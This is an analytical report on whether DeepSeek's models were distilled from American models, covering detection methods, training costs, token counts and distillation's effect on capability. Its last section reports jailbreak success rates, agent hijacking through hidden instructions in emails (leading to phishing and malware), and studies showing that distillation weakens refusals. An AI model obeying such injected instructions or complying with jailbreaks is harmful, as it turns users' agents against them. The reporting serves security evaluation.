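The same reasoning about dates could help with the Gemini claim. If the May 2025 update still used V3 Base and resembles a Gemini model that Google released in 2025, the resemblance would have to come from data that DeepSeek added after pre-training.

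### Comparing the suspect with models of known origin

Style studies struggle to establish what the suspect model would look like without distillation. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) address this by building comparison models, which they call shadow models. They train one group on the teacher's reasoning and another on reference answers to the same questions, then check which group the suspect resembles.

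The auditor gives every model the teacher's reasoning on question i and records the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens. Call this score g_i(f) for model f. A model that has trained on the teacher's reasoning usually finds it less surprising and scores higher. The auditor then compares the suspect's score with the two groups:

$$\Lambda(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\mathcal N\big(g_i(f);\,\mu_i^{D},\sigma_i^{D}\big)}{\mathcal N\big(g_i(f);\,\mu_i^{I},\sigma_i^{I}\big)}$$

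Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the scores on question i, with D for the distilled group and I for the independent one, and 𝒩 is the bell curve with that average and spread. Each term is positive when the suspect's score is more typical of the distilled group. The sum over all N questions becomes a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+K}{M+1}$$

M is the number of independent shadow models, and K is how many of them have a sum at least as high as the suspect's. With 50 shadow models, a suspect with a higher sum than all of them gets a p-value of 1/51, or just under 2%. If three have a sum at least as high as the suspect's, the p-value is 4/51, about 8%.

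Chen and Du used a Qwen teacher with 7 billion parameters, Llama students with 3 billion, 500 questions, and 50 distilled and 50 independent shadow models. A single question hardly separated the two groups, but all 500 together separated them perfectly. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. It also worked when the suspect had trained on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, though the scores moved closer to those of the independent group.

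This design deals with much of the problem of OpenAI text on the web. Both groups start from the same base model, so any OpenAI text that model was already trained on affects them equally. For R1, the natural base model would be V3 Base, which is public.

The computing power required is one obstacle. V3 Base has more than 200 times as many parameters as the students in the experiment, and even a p-value below 5% requires 20 shadow models of each kind. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect trained on the test questions, which an auditor would have to find in the teacher's logs. For R1, OpenAI would need to supply the prompts it attributes to DeepSeek, along with its models' full reasoning. If it had misattributed the prompts, the test could miss distillation that had taken place.

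The test also assumes that the suspect and the shadow models went through the same training. DeepSeek says R1 learned from R1-Zero's long reasoning, whereas Chen and Du's independent models learned from reference answers. Training on any long reasoning might make R1 better at predicting OpenAI's reasoning, and the test could wrongly flag R1 as distilled. An auditor could reduce this risk by training the independent group on reasoning from R1-Zero, which anyone can download, but neither group of shadow models would have gone through R1's later reinforcement learning.

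### Signals planted in advance

A provider can make detection easier by marking its answers before a distiller collects them. One established method uses a secret key and the last two tokens to choose half of the vocabulary as a "green list" for each new token. The provider's model then slightly favours tokens on that list. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but a student model trained on enough of it will also slightly favour the same tokens.

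To check a suspect, the provider measures the average probability g that it gives to green tokens in n different contexts. A model that never learned from marked text should average one half. The chance that such a model would reach g or higher is at most

$$p=e^{-2n(g-1/2)^2}$$

With 10,000 contexts, an average of 52% gives a p-value of about 0.0003, while 51% gives 0.14, which proves little.

Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling, which makes answers worse to train on, so that it marks them more efficiently. The older method raises every green token by the same amount, including ones that fit badly. Theirs consults a small proxy student and changes each token's score in proportion to

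$$\Delta_t=q_t\,(s_t-G)$$

where q_t is the proxy's probability for token t, s_t is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. If G is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The mark goes mostly on words that the student is likely to learn.

In the setting closest to practice, where the auditor could see only the student's text and the student differed from the proxy, the method detected 55% of distilled students with no false alarms among 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the older method. Customers would notice the drop in accuracy, because the teacher scored only 67% on school mathematics with a mark this strong, compared with about 80% with a weaker one.

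The signal also fades when the student trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only suspicious traffic. This protects honest customers and keeps marked text off the web, but makes such mixtures likely. A few thousand marked samples would have made up less than 1% of the 800,000 used to fine-tune R1.

Distillers can also rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them, which may remove a mark that depends on individual words. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the mark in the model's behaviour. A hidden instruction makes the teacher end some answers with a follow-up question, and the provider later checks whether a suspect model does so unusually often.

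Yang and colleagues trained 63 small student models from three families. When about a fifth of the training prompts included the instruction, the students asked a follow-up question in 16% to 32% of their answers, depending on the family. Students trained without marked data did so in 0% to 1.7% of theirs. In a test with 20 people, the marked chatbots' ratings were within 0.22 points of the ordinary chatbot's on a five-point scale.

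Those low baseline rates would not carry over to DeepSeek's models, because the students began as base models with no assistant training, while finished chatbots often ask follow-up questions anyway. Paraphrasing the prompts cut the teacher's own rate from 91% to 60% when every prompt carried the instruction, but the researchers did not test rewriting the answers. A distiller who noticed the habit could also delete the final question.

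### Tests that remain possible for DeepSeek's models

Fingerprints and watermarks could help with V3 or R1 only if OpenAI marked the answers that DeepSeek may have collected in 2024 when it sent them, since marks can't be added afterwards. OpenAI has not mentioned doing this in its published complaints. These methods are more likely to help with future models, particularly if DeepSeek keeps releasing its parameters, because an auditor can then read green-token probabilities directly.

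Researchers could extend the OpenHermes test without anyone's permission by fine-tuning V3 Base on human-written answers and checking whether the resulting model still resembled GPT-4o on those prompts. If it did, pre-training would be the likely cause. If it did not, the result would point to DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, but would not show how DeepSeek got that data.

Distillation inference could show more about R1, because it starts from the prompts that OpenAI says came from DeepSeek. It suits V4 less well, since DeepSeek built the final model by distilling its own expert models, so another company's influence would be indirect. R1's parameters and base model are already public, but OpenAI would have to provide the prompts and reasoning. It could give these to an independent auditor without publishing them.

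## How much of DeepSeek's ability and low cost can distillation explain?

Even if an audit found that OpenAI's outputs were used in R1's training, it would not show how much R1 had gained from them. US officials have linked distillation to both ability and cost. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), described distilled models as products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost".

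DeepSeek's best-known training runs each cost little, and customers pay little to use its models. It is much less clear whether the company as a whole spends little.

### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the most famous figure, a training cost of $5.576 million for V3. DeepSeek calculated it from 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said the total covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also says the official run never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, so the figure contains almost no failed work, and any failures came in the research it excludes.

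R1's additional training cost $294,000, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. That figure covers turning V3 Base into R1 but excludes the cost of V3 Base itself. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the resources behind AI models, had earlier guessed about $1 million. Its guess was too high partly because it assumed 64 attempts at each question, whereas DeepSeek used 16.

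DeepSeek did not advertise a training cost in the abstract or introduction of its V4 report, as it had for V3. It did give the model's size, which is enough for a rough estimate. Epoch AI uses a common rule for the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The number of operations needed for pre-training is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V4-Pro, with 49 billion parameters per token and 33 trillion tokens, needed about three times as many operations. V4-Flash, with 13 billion and 32 trillion, needed about three quarters as many as V3. If DeepSeek paid the same per operation as for V3, pre-training cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $4 million for V4-Flash.

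The Decoder reports much larger estimates for V3, from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares those servers with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading.

| Item | Cost | Who calculated it | What it leaves out |
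|---|---|---|---|
| V3's official training | $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Earlier research, experiments, staff, buying chips |
| R1's training on top of V3 | $294,000 | DeepSeek | V3 itself, staff, buying chips |
| V4-Pro's pre-training | About $16 million | The estimate above | All later training, research, staff, buying chips |
| Servers | About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate | SemiAnalysis | Staff |

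The V3 and SemiAnalysis figures can both be accurate because they measure different costs. The V3 figure is the price of renting 2,048 chips for about two months, while the SemiAnalysis figure covers owning and running tens of thousands of chips.

Outside checks support DeepSeek's figure for what it covers. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the reported chip hours were, if anything, high for a model of V3's design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

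The figure is also not unusual for one run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Both models are smaller than V3 and came out later, when developers had better methods, but they show that a training run can cost a few million dollars without anything suspicious happening.

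When R1 launched, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for it, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI thought that most of this difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin and that DeepSeek charged close to what it cost to run the model. In 2026 V4-Pro cost $3.48 and GPT-5.5 $30, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Distillation can contribute to such a gap, as Wildeford and Bearman argue, because a company that copies some of its rival's work has less research spending to recover from customers. But the gap doesn't measure how much of the work DeepSeek copied, since a company can also set low prices to win customers.

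### Savings that needed no teacher

Most of V3's low training cost has a public explanation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. (These experts are parts of one model, unlike the separate expert models DeepSeek later trained for V4.) Each of these layers has 256 selectable experts and uses eight of them per token, plus one expert that handles every token. V3 therefore stores 671 billion parameters but does only as much arithmetic per token as a 37-billion-parameter model.

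The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. Willison noted that Llama also took 11 times as many chip hours to train. The two ratios match partly by luck, because the companies used different chips and number formats, but the comparison shows that V3's design alone can account for a saving in chip hours of roughly this size.

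DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory than the usual 16-bit ones and are faster to multiply. But small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the method worked on an extremely large model.

Another problem was that the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, had the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections between chips. A mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on those connections because each token's data must travel to whichever chips hold its eight experts. Epoch AI calculated that sending the data to the experts could alone have taken more than 11 days if it had all gone over the slower network. Communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run once the return transfers and the calculations that adjust the parameters were included.

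DeepSeek's engineers avoided this by having the chips calculate while data was in transit, and by arranging the experts so that those a token needed were often close together. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the run used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity. They would have had to solve this problem even if they had only copied another model's answers.

DeepSeek had engineering help from Nvidia as well as from the American models that OpenAI accused it of distilling. On 29 January 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's memo, Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary about documents that the Select Committee on China had obtained in its investigation of Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), quotes his conclusion that Nvidia gave "extensive technical support that enabled DeepSeek" to reach frontier capabilities. He did not estimate how much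 the support contributed. The copying that Moolenaar complained of two weeks later could also have mattered, but his own committee's finding makes it hard to treat distillation as the whole explanation.

DeepSeek continued to cut costs this way with V4. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text that the previous model, V3.2, needed. These savings come mostly from compressing the stored text, and they make every long answer cheaper to produce.

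### What a teacher could have saved

An outside teacher model could have saved DeepSeek very little of the $5.576 million cost of training V3. Developers use a teacher's answers mainly in post-training, which took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip hours. At $2 an hour, that is $10,000, or less than 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek did use a teacher at this stage, but it says the teacher was one of its own early R1 models.

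R1's training data would also have cost little to generate. The roughly 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $9,500 to generate once at the price DeepSeek later charged for R1. Ten attempts at each sample would cost less than $100,000.

A teacher model could have saved DeepSeek more on research, which its published figure leaves out. Suppose a team wants its model to explain geometry proofs. It might spend months testing ways to produce good examples, mostly without success, before training on them for a few hundred dollars. If a stronger model can write the examples on the first day, the team skips those months but reports the same training cost. If DeepSeek used OpenAI's models this way, its V3 and R1 figures would be accurate but misleading, because OpenAI would have done part of the research that made the low-cost training possible.

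It is less clear how much distillation contributed to V3's ability. Mixture-of-experts layers, 8-bit numbers and careful networking explain how DeepSeek could process 14.8 trillion tokens for about $5.3 million, but only partly explain why V3 performed so well. Epoch AI noted that an older Llama model with 70 billion parameters took about twice as much computation to train and did much worse on tests. It attributed the difference mainly to V3's better design, but added that less was known about the quality of the training data. If outputs from OpenAI's models improved that data, they could have raised V3's ability without changing its training cost per token.

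V4's base models give some evidence that DeepSeek can improve a model before the stage at which distillation usually begins. V4-Flash's base version uses about a third as many parameters per token as V3.2's, yet it scored higher on 17 of the 24 tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek credits the design, the data and the training methods. The improvement came before supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on another company's answers cannot explain it. But DeepSeek added examples of work by AI agents late in pre-training, and it does not name the model or people who produced them.

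### How many tokens did DeepSeek take from Claude?

Anthropic published the only count of exchanges for DeepSeek, more than 150,000. Converting exchanges to tokens requires guessing their length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. CNAS applied his total to all three companies in Anthropic's report, which makes almost no difference because DeepSeek accounted for so few of the 16 million exchanges.

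At Lambert's lengths of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that R1's fine-tuning data contained 6.4 billion tokens, guessing that each of the 800,000 samples was 8,000 tokens long. The total is 4.3 billion by DeepSeek's own later figures.

The table compares each company's estimated total, including Alibaba's, with the 4.3 billion. Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank.

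| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Size relative to R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.35 to 0.87 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 8 to 20 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 30 to 75 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 67 to 167 times |

CNAS claimed that even divided among the three companies in Anthropic's first report, the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion for R1's fine-tuning data, or about one order of magnitude. But MiniMax alone ran about 80% of the exchanges, so an equal division overstates DeepSeek's share, which comes to between 23% and 59% of the 6.4 billion.

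The exchanges equal only about one token for every 4,000 to 10,000 in V3's pre-training data. This compares size only, since the exchanges are undated and may have come too late to be used in training either V3 or R1.

Lambert concluded that the exchanges would have a "negligible impact" on V4 or whichever model they were for. He thought a small team had probably run them as an experiment, without much of the company knowing. But he thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. His own institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3 and could reasonably have used ten times as many.

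The true figure could be higher because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected and attributed. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 430,000 exchanges to match R1's fine-tuning data, nearly three times the number Anthropic found. It could have run the rest through Claude accounts that Anthropic missed, or through GPT, Gemini and Grok, which the September advisory also listed as teacher models. Without a count from OpenAI, outsiders cannot work out how many exchanges, if any, Anthropic's count leaves out.

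The total could be lower. Lambert's assumed exchange lengths suit an agent working through a long programming task, but DeepSeek's exchanges included grading answers and rewriting sensitive questions, which may take a few hundred tokens. If the average was 2,000 tokens, the total was 300 million, or about 7% of R1's fine-tuning data. Part of each exchange is also the customer's own text, which teaches the student model nothing about how Claude writes or reasons.

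The number of tokens is also a poor measure of their value. A web page about celebrities may be as long as a worked solution to a hard geometry problem, but only the solution helps much with mathematics. R1's cold-start set, which nearly quadrupled V3 Base's AIME score, had only a few thousand examples. If they were as long as R1's average sample, 5,000 examples would total about 27 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for DeepSeek's exchanges based on Lambert's lengths. A small but well-chosen collection of a stronger model's reasoning could therefore have had a large effect.

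More data can also make a model worse. Lambert wrote that researchers have often seen this happen to a student model trained on a particular teacher model's outputs, because the new examples interact badly with the rest of the training. The companies have to experiment to find out which outputs help.

### How much do students gain?

The best way to measure the benefit of distillation would be to train a DeepSeek model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the original model, its training data or the distilled data, and that such an experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have to rely instead on models whose makers disclosed the distillation.

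Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) brings together the main examples. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, with these results on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
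| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with models that reached similar scores without it. The other models needed several times as much pre-training computation on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Smaller distilled models benefited less from distillation, especially on the harder mathematics test.

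DeepSeek trained these students on the roughly 800,000 written samples. Epoch AI was wrong to write that they had learned from R1's full probabilities. Training on text makes the result more relevant to OpenAI's complaint, because text is all an outsider can collect. But the samples included R1's complete reasoning, so a distiller that gets only summaries or final answers from an American model should expect to gain less.

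Because savings on two tests can exaggerate what a student model has learned, Epoch AI looked for examples covering a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation could account for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do noticeably worse on some tests, such as those requiring broad factual knowledge.

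From this evidence, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could make a developer's computing power several times more effective, but probably less than ten times. It called the evidence "patchy" and the estimate weak. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher models, so its mini models probably show what distillation can do under better conditions than DeepSeek would have had with false accounts.

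A severalfold gain would still be important. Epoch AI estimated that R1's total training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guessed that o1's took ten times as many. If distillation had made DeepSeek's computation three times as effective, it would explain about half of that tenfold difference on a multiplicative scale, leaving a factor of a little over three for V3's design and DeepSeek's other improvements. But the threefold figure is what distillation could achieve at its best, with a large and well-chosen dataset. It was not measured on R1, and no published evidence shows that DeepSeek had such a dataset from OpenAI.

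### The dispute over distillation's share

People who have looked at this evidence disagree widely, though some discuss China as a whole and others discuss particular companies.

| Who | Distillation's importance | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, NSA and CISA | The "core" of six Chinese companies' AI development | The scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| Mahmood | Chinese AI is "largely founded on" it | Chinese models trail American ones by a steady interval |
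| CNAS | A significant strategic threat, hard to measure | Companies would not invest so much in something useless |
| Toner | Some benefit, but unlikely to be the main factor | Other factors matter at least as much |
| Lambert | Useful early in post-training, with a shrinking effect | Reinforcement learning now provides more of the improvement |

CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not helping these companies. This is a good argument about Alibaba and MiniMax, which kept up millions of exchanges, but it is much weaker for DeepSeek. At $25 per million tokens, the official output price of Anthropic's Opus models in early 2026, DeepSeek's 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens would cost about $37,500 to $94,000, and resellers charge far less. A company with a large research budget could spend that much on an experiment it did not expect to work.

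CNAS also cites people in the Chinese industry, including Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". That suggests distillation is common, but neither he nor the others measured how much it contributed.

Toner told the Senate that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important as distillation. Chinese researchers produce real innovations, she said, and American companies can also lose secrets through hacking or departing employees. An important training secret may be short enough to state in one sentence, so a researcher can take it to a new employer without copying a file. She offered no measurement either, so her ranking of the factors is a judgement, though a cautious one because it allows that distillation may also be important.

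In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that a teacher model is most useful when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics. The developer can start by fine-tuning on good answers from a frontier model, but it must then produce and filter far more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert also doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders throughout reinforcement learning, because that would be too expensive and the grades are unreliable. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a model developer, likewise calls synthetic data from frontier models a very efficient way to start off a reasoning model, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

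If Lambert is right that reinforcement learning has reduced distillation's effect, the effect was probably larger in 2024, when developers got more of a model's ability from fine-tuning. V3 is therefore more likely than V4 to have benefited a lot. V3's post-training included little reinforcement learning by later standards, and its answers resemble GPT-4o's on one public set of prompts. DeepSeek says V4 also graded answers during its own training and learned to grade them better, with only a small set of human judgements. An outside model could have supplied examples to start this process, but DeepSeek would not have needed to consult it about every answer.

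Cutting Chinese AI companies off from distillation would show how much they depend on it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would set them back only temporarily and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups, which have data from their own products. On this view DeepSeek, an independent, has more reason to distil than a large group such as ByteDance.

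### Does the lag behind American models point to distillation?

Mahmood made the most ambitious argument for a large effect. He told the Select Committee that the best Chinese models were consistently a few months behind American ones, a pattern that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce. Distillation would produce it, because developers have to wait for a model to be released before they can copy it. But he also conceded to the committee that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

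The lag is less steady than he suggested. His figure of seven months comes from Epoch AI, whose measurements since 2023 range from four to 14 months. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index of model ability, the best American model led by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points that November. The gap widened during a year when, according to the US agencies, Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale. SCSP cautions that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that test scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from distillation.

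Even a perfectly steady lag would have other possible causes. One is a steady difference in computing power. Suppose the leader's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor g every year, and the follower always has 1/r as much. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\text{lag in years}=\frac{\log r}{\log g}$$

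If r and g are both 10, to use made-up values, the follower stays exactly one year behind without copying anything. If distillation then makes the follower's computing power three times as effective, r falls to 3.3 and the lag shortens to about six months, where it stays. The lag is steady in both cases of this example because the two companies grow at the same rate.

Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers has stayed roughly constant, and that this is why the gap in ability has too. An analyst would need reliable figures for r and g to work out distillation's effect from the length of the lag, but neither company publishes enough to calculate them.

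Another cause is imitation of ideas. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, other developers knew to pursue that approach. Several, including American ones, had reasoning models within months. Similarly, in 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the broad outlines of its design.

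A third alternative is theft, which Mahmood discussed in his own testimony. He described how a former employee stole Google's trade secrets and warned that Chinese hackers target American AI companies. Stolen methods would also let a Chinese developer follow a few months behind, so the lag is not evidence of which kind of copying, if any, was responsible.

Test results by subject don't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science, mathematics and programming than in abstract puzzles. This could be because distillers collect answers in the subjects that are easiest to copy, or because developers with few chips concentrate on the subjects their customers pay for.

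If distilled models mainly do well on popular tests, as the White House memorandum suggests, their lag in real use is longer than the published figures. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. Lebovic replies that a distilled model can now be better than American ones at some tasks, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Imitation alone could not have made a model better than every available teacher model. Distillation, shared ideas or a shortage of chips could each produce the lag of three to six months that DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro's reasoning.

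## Do copied models lose their safeguards?

According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI told the committee that distillation often copies a model's capabilities without its safeguards, which makes misuse easier in fields such as biology and chemistry. The News International quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese models were "actively cutting corners" on safe training.

The safeguard is mostly refusal. A well-trained model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example. DeepSeek's models may refuse too rarely for reasons unrelated to distillation, and rare refusals are dangerous only if the models' answers give people real help.

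### Tests of DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers sent openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

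CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for stealing two-factor login codes of 37% with R1 and 4% with the American models. American models are vulnerable too. In a later contest that CAISI described, attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once.

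Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so results from people with other interests are a useful check. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 gave harmful answers to all 50 jailbreak prompts in an early test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. DeepSeek's own tests also suggest that its safeguards are weak.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded parameters, without the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. The filter checks a user's question for risky keywords, then has V3 review any flagged conversation and decide whether to withdraw the answer. The safety supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports results with and without this filter. DeepSeek's staff wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to violent crime, combined them with 2,232 jailbreak prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge the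 answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate R1's weakness, so its figure of 85.9% is strong evidence that the unfiltered model is easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for direct questions but not for jailbreaks. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the American models' results include their companies' filters. DeepSeek's own filter works well in this test, though it rejects 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright. But anyone who downloads R1 has to supply their own filter.

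There is less government evidence about V4. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4-Pro's ability and cost in April but published no safety results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, used V4 for comparison. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test, which included V4.

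In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4-Pro for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They found that it refused every harmful request they made directly, but their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. They used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter DeepSeek ran there did not stop them.

### Why a student may not learn to refuse

In its issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum directly blamed distillation for the loss of safeguards, writing that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their source models' safety training. It did not support this with an experiment.

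The reasoning behind the claim is plausible. Suppose a developer collects GPT's answers to 10,000 algebra and programming questions. None of these questions calls for a refusal, so a student model trained on the answers gets no examples of refusing. If GPT did refuse a few, the developer would probably delete those replies as useless. The student model could learn to refuse by imitation, but only if the developer kept such examples.

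Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied a medical model, Meditron-7B. They collected its answers to harmless medical questions and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 of them, for about $12. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 46% for the same Llama model before training. But Meditron-7B gave unsafe answers to 66%, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The experiment also doesn't show that Meditron-7B's text caused the increase in unsafe answers, because training on medical answers written by people might have had the same effect.

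Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small models that already refused many harmful requests on a public set of harmless instructions. One version of each model learned only from the answers in the dataset, and another also learned from a larger model's probabilities. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two public tests.

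| Student | Test | Before training (%) | Dataset answers only (%) | With a teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

In most of these cases, training without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation, with Llama's HarmBench result the clearest exception. The format of the training text also mattered a great deal. These figures come from training with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers removed the markers, Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure after distillation was only 19.2%, with the same teacher and questions. Further training of almost any kind, including distillation,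 can therefore weaken refusals.

### Why a student may inherit its teacher's caution

A student can also pick up a teacher's attitude to harmful requests from answers that have nothing to do with them. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this with a Llama model and a Qwen model. They weakened each teacher's refusals by altering its internal calculations, collected its answers to harmless prompts, and trained students from the same model family on them. Other students learned from the unaltered teachers. The researchers then sent every model 100 harmful requests and calculated how much of the weakness had passed on:

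$$\tau=\frac{s_{\text{weakened}}-s_{\text{intact}}}{t_{\text{weakened}}-t_{\text{intact}}}$$

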